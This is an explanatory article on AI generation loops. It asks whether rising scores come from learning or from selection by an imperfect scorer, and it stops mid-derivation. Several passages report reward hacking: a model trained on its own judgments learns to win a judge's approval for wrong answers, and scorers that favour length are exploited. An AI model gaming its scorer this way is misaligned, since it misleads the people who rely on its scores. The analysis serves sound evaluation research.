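# When an AI system's output improves over repeated cycles: learning by the system or selection by its scorer

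## The generation loop and the two questions it raises

A generation loop repeatedly produces outputs with an AI system, scores them automatically, keeps some and starts the next round from those. Engineers run such loops to write software, search for new mathematical constructions, tune the training of other models, and make training data for language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots). The scores often rise from round to round even though nobody has told the system how to improve, which can make it look as if the system is learning.

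Autoresearch, a loop created by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, drew wide attention in 2026. An AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) receives a script that trains a small language model. It changes the script, runs the training for at most five minutes, and keeps the change if a chosen measure of error has fallen. According to Fortune (2026), Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain. The script improved, while the model editing it stayed the same. Fortune noted that the agent was not refining its own training, although the loop reminded many observers of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI keeps rewriting its own code and training.

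### One cycle, step by step

Suppose someone wants a persuasive essay about school uniforms. A language model drafts ten versions, and a second model scores each out of 100. A short program pastes only the highest-scoring version into the drafting model's next prompt, with a request for ten new versions. After twenty rounds, the top score has risen from 62 to 91.

The steps are generate, score, keep and carry over, and one full pass through them is a cycle. The drafting model is the generator. In other loops, the generator is an agent together with its prompts, notes and tools. Each of the ten essays is a candidate. The marking model is the scorer, the automated evaluator whose grade decides what the loop keeps. Quality is how well an output does what its designers or users want, regardless of its grade. The winning essay is the carried state, meaning whatever passes from one cycle to the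 next.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) writes the cycle as two functions. An improver $U$ takes the current stage, a record of past interactions and some randomness, and makes a proposal. A selection rule $J$ then chooses what the next stage will be, and it may keep the old one. In simplified notation:

$$\text{proposal} = U(\text{stage}, \text{record}, \text{randomness})$$

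$$\text{next stage} = J(\text{stage}, \text{proposal}, \text{record})$$

The scores of successive stages can rise even if $U$ never changes, provided $J$ rejects every proposal that scores worse.

Much depends on what the loop carries over. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) contrasts FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which carry over programs while the loop around them stays fixed, with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that carries over rewritten versions of itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of 114 studies, distinguishes changes more finely. A change may affect only the answer to the current task. It may persist in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), prompts, memory or code, and so affect later tasks. It may also alter the procedure that proposes improvements, or the evaluator.

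The essay loop changes only the current answer. Its later drafts are better because they start from a better draft, but the same model, given a new topic in an empty prompt, will write as it did before the first cycle. So the model has not learned, if learning means a lasting change in the system that alters how it performs on new tasks when nothing selects among its outputs. Adding a file of writing advice that the model reads before every task could count as learning by that definition, just as changing its weights could. Saving notes that make no difference to its later work would not. Learning in this sense may raise the quality of the output or only its score.

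### What the scorer can see

Scorers differ greatly in how much of an output's quality they can detect. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of self-improvement loops, ranks scorers by reliability, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top. A proof checker examines every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, but it cannot assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

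Tests and other feedback from running a program rank below proof checkers. A test suite checks a program's behavior only on the inputs it contains. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems that had 34 tests each on average, but trained a model with a scorer that ran only the two simplest. They wanted the scorer to resemble people checking code, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program could therefore earn full marks even if it failed all the other tests. Measurements of resources, such as running time or memory use, probably belong at about this level too. They may be exact, but they don't show how the program achieved the result.

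Learned judges are another kind of scorer. One type is the reward model, a network that learns from examples to predict which outputs people prefer. Another is an ordinary language model instructed to grade. Such a judge often has only the question and the candidate answer, with no correct answer for comparison. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the judge therefore scores how plausible the candidate looks.

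The scorer may also respond to features unrelated to correctness. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. The test used fifty pairs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures matter less than the spread between models.

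Evidence from longer texts is also mixed, with some judges favoring length on some material. In *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated peer review, model reviewers gave higher scores to longer manuscripts, out of line with human reviewers. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human graders' marks on one essay collection correlated with word count at 0.71, and the model's marks correlated clearly less. On another collection, the model was moderately more sensitive to length than the humans.

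Intrinsic signals, such as the generator's confidence or the agreement among its answers, rank lowest. They use no information from outside the model.

### Why the scorer sets the ceiling

Loops of this kind have become very common. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them date from 2026. The quarterly count in the core of the sample rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The search queries favoured recent and busy topics, so the count likely rose faster than the field grew. Nearly all of these papers study improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system.

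The survey's central claim is that each loop replaces human judgment with some signal, and the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve. Demonstrated gains are largest in formal proof and code, where checking is most reliable, and smallest where the only check is the model's own judgment. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The limit exists because the keep step responds only to differences in score. If two essays get the same score and one contains a false claim, the loop does not favor the accurate one.

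When all the candidates score nearly the same, their scores no longer give a basis for selection. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving coding agents, found that long searches against a fixed evaluation stalled once the population had become strong and the candidates all looked about equally good. They have a stake in this finding because their own system periodically replaces its evaluator with a stricter one. They still check each new evaluator against a fixed set of examples with known answers, and they concede that this limits the evaluation to what those examples can measure.

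The ceiling is on quality, and the score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving, or even while quality falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this. It treats agents as programs and the scorer as a gate that must always finish and answer yes or no, and it shows that no gate can approve every real improvement and nothing else. By a classical theorem, a program can refer to its own code, so one can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then misbehaves if the gate approves it and works properly if the gate rejects it, which makes either verdict wrong.

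Perfect checking becomes possible again if the gate only has to evaluate behaviour within a time limit, over a finite list of proposals, but the checking is then perfect only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. They use artificial programs, so their construction shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

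### Two questions, four answers

When a score rises, there are two questions to ask. The first is whether the generator changed or only the choice among its outputs. The second is whether quality rose or only the score. People combine these questions in phrases like "is it learning or is it just selection pressure?", but answering one does not answer the other.

If the average or best score rises because the loop keeps high scorers, while the generator stays unchanged, the rise is a selection effect. Selection can still be worthwhile. If a model writes fifty programs and the loop picks one that passes a complete test suite, the user gets a correct program, though the model is no better at programming than before. Real test suites are rarely complete. If the scorer is one of the judges that favor longer essays, the same procedure picks the longest essay, and quality may not improve.

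Generators that do change can also either improve at the task or only score higher. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model on its own valid plans, and it then solved more planning problems, including longer ones. Zhou trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20.

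| | Quality rose | Only the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the choice among outputs changed** | The loop picks the program that passes a complete test suite. | The loop picks the longest essay because the judge likes length, as three of the five judges that Soumik tested do. |
| **The generator changed** | The planner of Corrêa and colleagues solves longer problems after training on its own valid plans. | The model that Zhou trained gives wrong answers that convince the judge more often. |

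The judge's weakness does not depend on training, either. In another experiment, Zhou kept the generator fixed and had the judge pick the program it rated highest from sixteen candidates. The judge's approval of the chosen program exceeded the real pass rate by 0.20 with one candidate and by 0.588 with sixteen, while the pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

Two terms describe cases in which the score rises but quality does not. The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the weakening or reversal of the link between score and quality when a process optimises the score. Reward hacking is raising the score in a way that leaves quality unchanged or lowers it. Detecting either requires a held-out check, a measurement of quality that the loop does not use as input or for selection. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 90 studies describe their own systems as recursively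 self-improving, but only 60% of those report results on tasks that played no part in selection. In a random sample coded by human readers, the figure was 45%.

Actual loops can also be hard to place in a single cell. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents rewrote a simulated robot's software for 123 rounds. Their changes kept passing their tests, and at least one, a better grasp, held up on scenes and a task the agents had never seen. Yet the robot never succeeded at the target task, putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. Whether quality rose therefore depends on whether one measures the grasp or the target task. This was a single run without a control group, but any loop that scores parts of a job could produce the same split.

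The two questions call for different comparisons. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests holding the evaluator fixed to see whether the generation of candidates has changed, and rescoring the same candidates with different versions of the evaluator to see whether selection has changed. Neither comparison establishes that the work is better; that still requires a held-out check.

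### The inference in premises

The reasoning that leads people from a rising score to a learning system is short:

1. The output improved over the cycles.
2. Nobody instructed the improvement.
3. Therefore the system learned.

The conclusion follows only if an improvement nobody instructed can come only from learning, a premise people seldom state. The distinction between learning and selection casts doubt on that premise. The distinction between quality and score casts doubt on the claim that the output improved, as does every case of reward hacking, with or without training. The more guidance a scorer, a prompt or a set of saved notes already contains, the weaker the claim that nobody instructed the improvement.

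An argument can have a false premise and still have a true conclusion. The mathematics model that Zhou trained did not improve at mathematics, so the first premise of the inference is false for it, but it had still learned how to get the judge to accept wrong answers.

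## How selection raises scores when the system does not change

Output can improve without any learning, even when nobody has instructed the system to improve it. Suppose a generator writes ten essays in every cycle, each from the same prompt. The loop saves the best essay so far but never shows it to the generator. In every cycle, the essays score 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average) of 10. The saved essay's score will still rise over the cycles.

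### The best of many draws

Treat each score as a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A single draw is average on average, but the best of several tends to lie well above the average, and the more draws there are, the higher it tends to be. For $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the largest is

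$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The product under the integral covers the case where one draw lands at $x$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it. The factor $n$ appears because any of the $n$ draws could be the largest.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the smallest and largest draws. The bell curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half that distance, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The essay loop reaches a hundred draws in its tenth cycle.

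| Cycle | Essays so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.87 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.04 | 80.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.25 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.51 | 85.1 |

The average essay scores 60 in every cycle, but the second cycle adds 3.3 points to the last column and the tenth adds 0.4. Someone who saw only that column could easily think the system was learning steadily and slowing as it neared its limit.

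For large $n$ the expected maximum grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that it can never exceed this value. For any positive number $\delta$,

$$e^{\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta \max X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta X_i}\big] = n\,e^{\delta^2/2}$$

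The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \le \frac{\ln n}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}$, and setting $\delta = \sqrt{2\ln n}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

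The formula gives poor estimates for the numbers of draws that matter here. It gives 2.15 for ten draws and 3.03 for a hundred, and Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". A correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) lowers the two figures to 1.63 and 2.56, much closer to the true values. The square root does show how quickly the returns diminish. Going from ten draws to a hundred adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going on to a thousand adds only another 0.73.

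The proof does not require independent draws, so the ceiling also applies to essays that resemble one another, though selection gains less from them. If half the variance in scores comes from something all the essays share, such as an awkward topic, the best essay's expected lead over the average falls to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, of what it would be with independent draws. Selection therefore gains little when a generator writes near-copies of the same essay.

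Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If scores are capped at 100, the best score must eventually level off. If rare outputs score extremely well, the best score can climb faster than in the table. For an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, it grows in proportion to $\ln n$. So a curve that doesn't match $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is not evidence of learning.

### A record that cannot fall

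Many charts of such loops plot the best score so far. If $B_t$ is the record after cycle $t$ and $S_t$ is the best new score in that cycle, then

$$B_t = \max(B_{t-1},\, S_t) \;\ge\; B_{t-1}$$

Whatever happens to the generator, the record can fall only if the loop scores the saved output again and replaces the old grade with the new one. If an update damaged the generator halfway through the run, the chart would go flat, as it also would during a stretch of ordinary bad luck.

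The table gives averages over many runs, so its scores rise more smoothly than those of a single run. With an unchanged generator, the best essay of the first $k$ cycles is equally likely to have come from any of them, so cycle $k$ sets a new record with probability $1/k$. Ten cycles produce 2.9 records on average, counting the first cycle as one. In a typical run, the best score rises a few times, mostly in early cycles, and stays flat in between. Readers can easily mistake each rise for a discovery.

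The curve changes shape when each cycle starts from the previous winner. In Autoresearch, for example, each edit begins from the script that survived the previous round. Suppose a revision's score equals the score of the draft it started from plus a random step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten revisions then gains about three points in every cycle, and the gains do not slow down. Even if the average revision makes a draft two points worse, the best of ten is still about one point better. In practice, good edits probably become harder to find as a draft improves, which would slow the gains. But the average candidate score and the best score so far can both rise steadily while the generator gets no better at revising, even if its revisions make drafts worse on average.

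### The winner's curse

An essay may score high because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. The loop selects essays by score alone, so the ones it keeps tend to be both good and overrated. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

The simplest model writes the score $S$ as quality $Q$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. Let the two be independent and normal, both with mean zero, so that zero stands for an average essay and the scorer is right on average. Write their variances (squared standard deviations) as $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. To find the expected quality of an essay with a given score, look for the constant $b$ that makes the remainder $Q - bS$ unrelated to the score:

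$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q - bS,\; S) = \sigma_Q^2 - b\,(\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2) = 0$$

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. The score then carries no information about the remainder, whose average is zero, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = bS = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S$$

The same formula applies to the winner because the loop chose it by score alone. Once we know its score, learning that it beat the others adds no information about its quality.

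With a hundred candidates, and quality and error each having variance 1, the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, so the expected best score is $1.41 \times 2.51 = 3.55$. The factor $b$ is one half, so the winner's expected quality is 1.77 and the other half of its expected score is error.

A less accurate scorer makes the top score higher. In the next table, there are still a hundred candidates and a quality variance of 1, and only the scorer's error changes.

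| Variance of the error | Expected best score | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

The worst scorer produces the largest rise in scores but selects the weakest essay. Top scores from loops with different scorers are therefore hard to compare, even when the scorers use the same scale.

More candidates widen the gap between score and quality. If quality and scoring error have equal variances, the winner of ten has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. Increasing the number of candidates to a hundred adds 1.37 to the expected score and 0.68 to the expected quality. This is one of four kinds of Goodhart effect, and it is mild under these assumptions because quality keeps rising at a fixed fraction of the score. That fraction can be very small, as it was when Zhou's judge picked programs from an unchanging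 generator.

Decision analysts studied the same problem before anyone built these loops. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85, which is the expected maximum of three draws.

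The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced an error in their simulation and raised most of the figures. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time but can still expect a disappointment of 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

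Over a long run, a loop that works tends to fill up with candidates of similar quality. The coding-agent searches of Iacob and colleagues stalled at about that stage. When candidates are nearly equal, the scorer's error more often decides which one wins, and new records increasingly go to lucky candidates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, which in the model above means multiplying the score by $b$. But $b$ depends on two variances, and a log of scores gives only their sum. Scoring the same essays twice helps if the error is random noise that differs between gradings, because the disagreement between the two grades then measures it. Much of a learned judge's error is probably consistent across gradings. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will overrate the same long answer both times, so its two grades will agree and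 its error will look like quality. Only a held-out check can expose this consistent error.

### The Price equation

The essay loop that never reused its winners was a simple case. Most loops both select and revise, and an equation from evolutionary biology separates how much each contributes to a rise in the average score.

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, derived it to describe how the frequency of a gene changes from parents to offspring. In a generation loop, the parents are the drafts in one cycle and the offspring are the drafts made from them in the next. Let $s_i$ be the score of draft $i$, and let $w_i$ be its number of offspring divided by the average number, so that the $w_i$ average to 1. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the difference between the average score of its offspring and its own score. The new average is the mean of $w_i(s_i + \Delta s_i)$. Subtracting the old average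 leaves

$$\Delta\bar{s} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is the change that comes from giving some drafts more offspring than others, with every score held fixed. The transmission term is the change between the surviving drafts and their offspring.

Suppose four drafts score 4, 5, 6 and 9, for an average of 6. The loop drops the two lowest and makes the same number of revisions from each of the other two.

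| Draft | Score | Relative number of offspring | Average score of its revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | none |
| B | 5 | 0 | none |
| C | 6 | 2 | 6.6 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 8.8 |

C and D average 7.5, so selection alone has raised the average by 1.5 before any revision. The covariance is also 1.5, because the mean of $w_i s_i$ is $(12 + 18)/4 = 7.5$ and the old average is 6. The revisions average 7.7. The remaining gain of 0.2 is transmission, the average of a 0.6 gain on C and a 0.2 loss on D.

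One of Price's examples from outside genetics was a course that students are more or less likely to pass depending on their IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the selection term gives the whole difference in average IQ between entrants and graduates. The graduates have a higher average IQ only because the other students left, but someone who compared just the two averages might credit the teaching. If IQs do change during the course, the second term is needed as well.

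The equation also applies to quality. Suppose a careful reader would have given the four drafts 5, 6, 4 and 7, an average of 5.5. The two that the loop kept, C and D, also average 5.5. Selection then raised the average score by 1.5 without changing the average quality, because having offspring was correlated with score but not with quality.

### What the transmission term mixes together

The selection and transmission terms do not cleanly separate selection from learning. The 0.2 in the example could come from learning, if the generator's weights or notes had changed and it now revised better than before. It could also come from an unchanged generator that can improve a decent draft. Copying errors lower the transmission term, for instance when a loop passes on a summary of a draft and loses a good paragraph.

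The winner's curse also lowers the transmission term. If the scorer's errors are independent at each grading and have the same variance as quality, drafts C and D would lose about half their lead over the average when graded again unedited. Their average would drop from 7.5 to 6.75. The transmission term would then start at −0.75, so an observed +0.2 would mean that the revisions added 0.95. Likewise, the term could be near zero even if the generator had learned a good deal. Separating these causes takes an experiment, such as giving the same drafts to a frozen copy of the generator.

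The selection term can also include learning. Some loops keep a population of coding agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and let the best ones produce the next generation. If the loop drops the weaker agents and copies the stronger ones exactly, the transmission term is zero (apart from scorer luck) and the whole rise counts as selection. But the resulting system is a different agent from the average one at the start, and it may do better on new tasks with no selection. If it does, it has learned by the definition used here. The meaning of the terms depends on whether the average is over outputs or over the agents that produce them.

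Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the same split and derives a common form for natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. If one equation covers both natural selection and gradient descent, we can't tell which took place by fitting it to a run. Frank describes the equation as a notation for change, with no assumptions about how the values change.

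Biologists have argued for decades over how useful such a notation is. Price himself became disappointed with it. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that it was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The same problem arises in the example. If the four drafts had scored 5, 5.5, 6 and 7.5, the same rule of keeping the top two would have added 0.75 instead of 1.5, because the drafts differed less. A shrinking selection term may therefore mean that the candidates have become more alike, so it is weak evidence about the scorer.

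*The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* criticizes the equation more harshly, objecting that its users borrow regression coefficients from statistics without estimating anything and impose a linear form on processes that may not be linear. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defends the equation as a general theory of selection but grants that prediction is not its main use. The dispute has limited relevance to generation loops, because splitting 1.7 points into 1.5 and 0.2 is arithmetic and needs no statistical model. The criticism does apply to anyone who uses the split from one cycle to forecast the next, since both terms can change when the drafts change.

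### Whether selection counts as improvement

If the scorer is accurate, selection really does improve the outputs, even though it only picks out what the generator could already produce and leaves the generator no better. Suppose the generator succeeds in 5% of its attempts in the earlier example, where the loop uses a complete test suite to pick one of fifty programs. At least one of fifty independent attempts will then be correct 92% of the time, but a fifty-first attempt would still have a 5% chance of being correct.

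Selection remains useful when the scorer is imperfect. In the case with equal variances, the winner of a hundred is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, even though its score makes that lead look twice as large. The winner usually isn't the best of the hundred. Gwern notes that the top candidate on one measure is rarely the top one on another, even when the two are closely related, and that having more candidates makes it less likely that one will be top on both. The top candidate on one measure is still usually well above average on both.

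Selection improves the output without changing the system. The next programming problem will need another fifty attempts and another complete test suite, and if nobody can write that suite, the success rate goes back to 5%. If each cycle builds on the previous winners, the gain may accumulate over many cycles, but it accumulates in the draft or the script. That is enough for the many users who want only the script, but not for someone who expects the system to do better on a task it hasn't seen.

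## How a system learns from outputs that were selected

A system will do better on tasks it hasn't seen only if the loop carries over something that changes how the system works. One way to check whether it has learned is to give the versions from before and after the run the same new tasks, with one attempt at each. Several common designs make the result harder to interpret.

### What has learned, if anything

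The clearest way a system can learn from selected outputs is through changes to its weights, but a model hasn't learned if its performance on new tasks stays the same, no matter how many weights changed.

If the weights stay fixed and the essay loop keeps a growing file of advice, any learning belongs to the model and the file together, because without the file the model writes as it did before. The same is true of a skill library, a folder of programs that an agent wrote earlier and can call again. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type that plans from formal descriptions of its surroundings. The researchers did no fine-tuning (further training of an existing model's weights), but the knowledge the system captured after a successful trial could help it on later tasks.

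A rewritten prompt can hold the same kind of knowledge, but there may be two learners. In *RLPE* (2026), an "advisor" model reads a prompt and the records of runs that used it, then writes a revision. If the model that answers the questions does better on new ones with the revised prompt, the model and prompt together have learned. The advisor has learned only if it has become better at revising prompts. To compare advisors on that skill, the experimenters gave them the same starting prompts and measured how much each advisor's revisions improved performance. An agent that rewrites its own code does both jobs, and it can get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting.

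A loop that replays a saved answer has learned nothing. If it stores its best essay on school uniforms and prints it whenever the topic comes up, its score on that topic stays high, but its scores on other topics don't change. Weights can store answers too, so a model tested on its training tasks may be recalling solutions rather than working them out. The check must therefore use new tasks whose answers aren't already in the carried state.

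Some improvements last only for one conversation. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model works through several steps with grades of its earlier answers in its prompt. Accuracy improves, but the weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without the grades, so this isn't learning by the definition used here. The information in the grades accounts for only part of the gain. With false grades, the model was less accurate than with real ones but still beat the plain baseline, perhaps because marking an answer wrong leads the model to re-examine questions it usually fails.

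The scorer can also be the part that learns. *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Selector* (Tian et al., 2026) uses a language model to write programs that propose plans, and trains a separate selector to choose which plan to carry out. If the selector ranks new plans better than it did before training, it has learned, even if the language model's proposals are no better.

### Training on what the loop kept

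Learning and selection can both contribute to the same improvement. When a loop trains its generator on the outputs it kept, selection determines what the generator learns. The Price equation would divide the resulting gain into a selection part and a transmission part, though both come from the same choice of which outputs to keep.

REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, gives each of a model's outputs a reward and makes the rewarded outputs more probable. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model only on its valid outputs moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE does with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest.

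Let $x$ be a task and $y$ a trace, meaning the model's written reasoning together with its answer. The model has weights $\theta$ and produces $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 if the trace is valid and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is

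$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice the algorithm estimates this average from $N$ sampled traces. Every invalid trace has a reward of 0 and drops out of the sum. If $N_+$ traces are valid, the estimate becomes

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{valid}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Fine-tuning on the valid traces minimizes a loss that is low when the model gives those traces a high probability:

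$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{valid}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Taking the gradient of this loss and comparing the two expressions gives

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

REINFORCE does gradient ascent on $J$ and fine-tuning does gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}$, so both move the weights in the same direction and differ only in step length. Fine-tuning averages over only the valid traces, while REINFORCE averages over all of them. If 52 of 1,000 traces are valid, the REINFORCE step is 0.052 times as long as the fine-tuning step at the same learning rate.

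Strictly, this holds for traces that come from the current model. After the first update the model has changed, and the traces come from a slightly different one. Loops also often reuse old successes, so Corrêa and colleagues extend the proof to a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ of the valid traces comes from an earlier generation. Let $\rho$ be the earlier model's probability of writing a given trace, divided by the current model's. Importance sampling, a standard way of reweighting samples from one distribution to stand in for another, then gives each valid trace a reward proportional to

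$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\rho$$

The exact ratio also includes a constant that depends on how often each model succeeds, which this example ignores. Suppose half the traces are old. A valid trace that the earlier model was four times as likely to write as the current model gets a weight of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$, one that the earlier model would never have written gets 0.5, and invalid traces still get 0. Training therefore gives the most weight to old successes that the current model has become unlikely to repeat, which may help explain why pooling old traces protects against forgetting.

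### Whoever filters the data sets the reward

Whatever decides which traces stay in the training data acts as the reward, even if nobody writes down $R$. If a program checks the plans, the model trains towards valid plans, whereas a filter that kept the outputs that freed the most disk space would train it towards freeing disk space. The person running the fine-tuning may think of the filter as data cleaning and not realize that it acts as a reward.

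Corrêa and colleagues worry most about filters that no one designed. People tend to post a chatbot's answers online when the answers worked or pleased them, and developers train later models on text from the web. They cite GPT-3.5, whose web data included text that users had produced with GPT-3. The users' reasons for posting then act as a reward, which could work against the developer's safety training. A checker's biases could also build up over several generations. Corrêa and colleagues argue for these risks but do not test them.

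Even its own filter favored brevity as well as validity. It kept at most one trace per task, the one with the shortest plan or, in a tie, the least reasoning. A task that the model solved every time therefore counted no more than one it had solved once. The 0/1 reward in the proof treats all valid traces alike. The researchers also tried keeping several traces per task and breaking ties at random, but both variants performed worse.

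### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 4B, a small language model with four billion weights. They generated 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of two to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five robots that collect samples and images on Mars, and in Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes around a grid of walls. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers added the correct plans to the training data for the next generation, and they trained a separate model for each domain.

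| Domain | Base model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Increase | Solved in all three runs, base to generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 196% | 5 to 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 401% | 1 to 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 196% | 9 to 60 |

The middle columns give the number of solved tasks, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain came in the first three generations, and the fifth generation still failed about 80% to 90% of the tasks. Runs of up to ten generations showed smaller gains but no clear sign of model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output.

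The paper's general scheme trains each generation from the one before. In the experiments, the researchers instead fine-tuned the base model afresh each time on the pooled traces of all earlier generations, so no generation inherited its predecessor's weights. What one generation learned could reach the next only through the plans that the filter kept, which makes it hard to treat learning and selection as rival explanations of the improvement.

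The paper also includes a Blocksworld comparison without the filter. The fifth generation then trained on 4,017 traces, right or wrong, and solved 79.3 tasks. With the filter it trained on 356 traces and solved 154.0. The share of the gain that appears without filtering is

$$\frac{79.3 - 52.0}{154.0 - 52.0} = \frac{27.3}{102.0} \approx 27\%$$

The filter does not necessarily account for the other 73%, because the gains from unfiltered training and from filtering need not be additive. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that unfiltered training teaches the model to write the planning language correctly and follow instructions. Suppose half the base model's plans are correctly written and a tenth are sound, independently of each other, so that 5% pass. Raising only the first figure to 75% brings the pass rate to 7.5%, and raising only the second to 20% brings it to 10%. Doing both brings it to 15%.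 The separate gains of 2.5 and 5 points sum to 7.5, but the combined gain is 10 points, because correcting the syntax lets more plans pass when more of them are sound.

The two runs also trained on different data. The wrong plans in the unfiltered set may have taught bad habits along with good syntax. If so, practice with syntax alone would have contributed more than 27%. The share also depends on when it is measured. It was about a third at generation 3, because the unfiltered run had already peaked at 84.3 tasks.

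It's somewhat surprising that training without a filter helped at all. If every trace gets a reward of 1, the expected REINFORCE update is zero, because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1:

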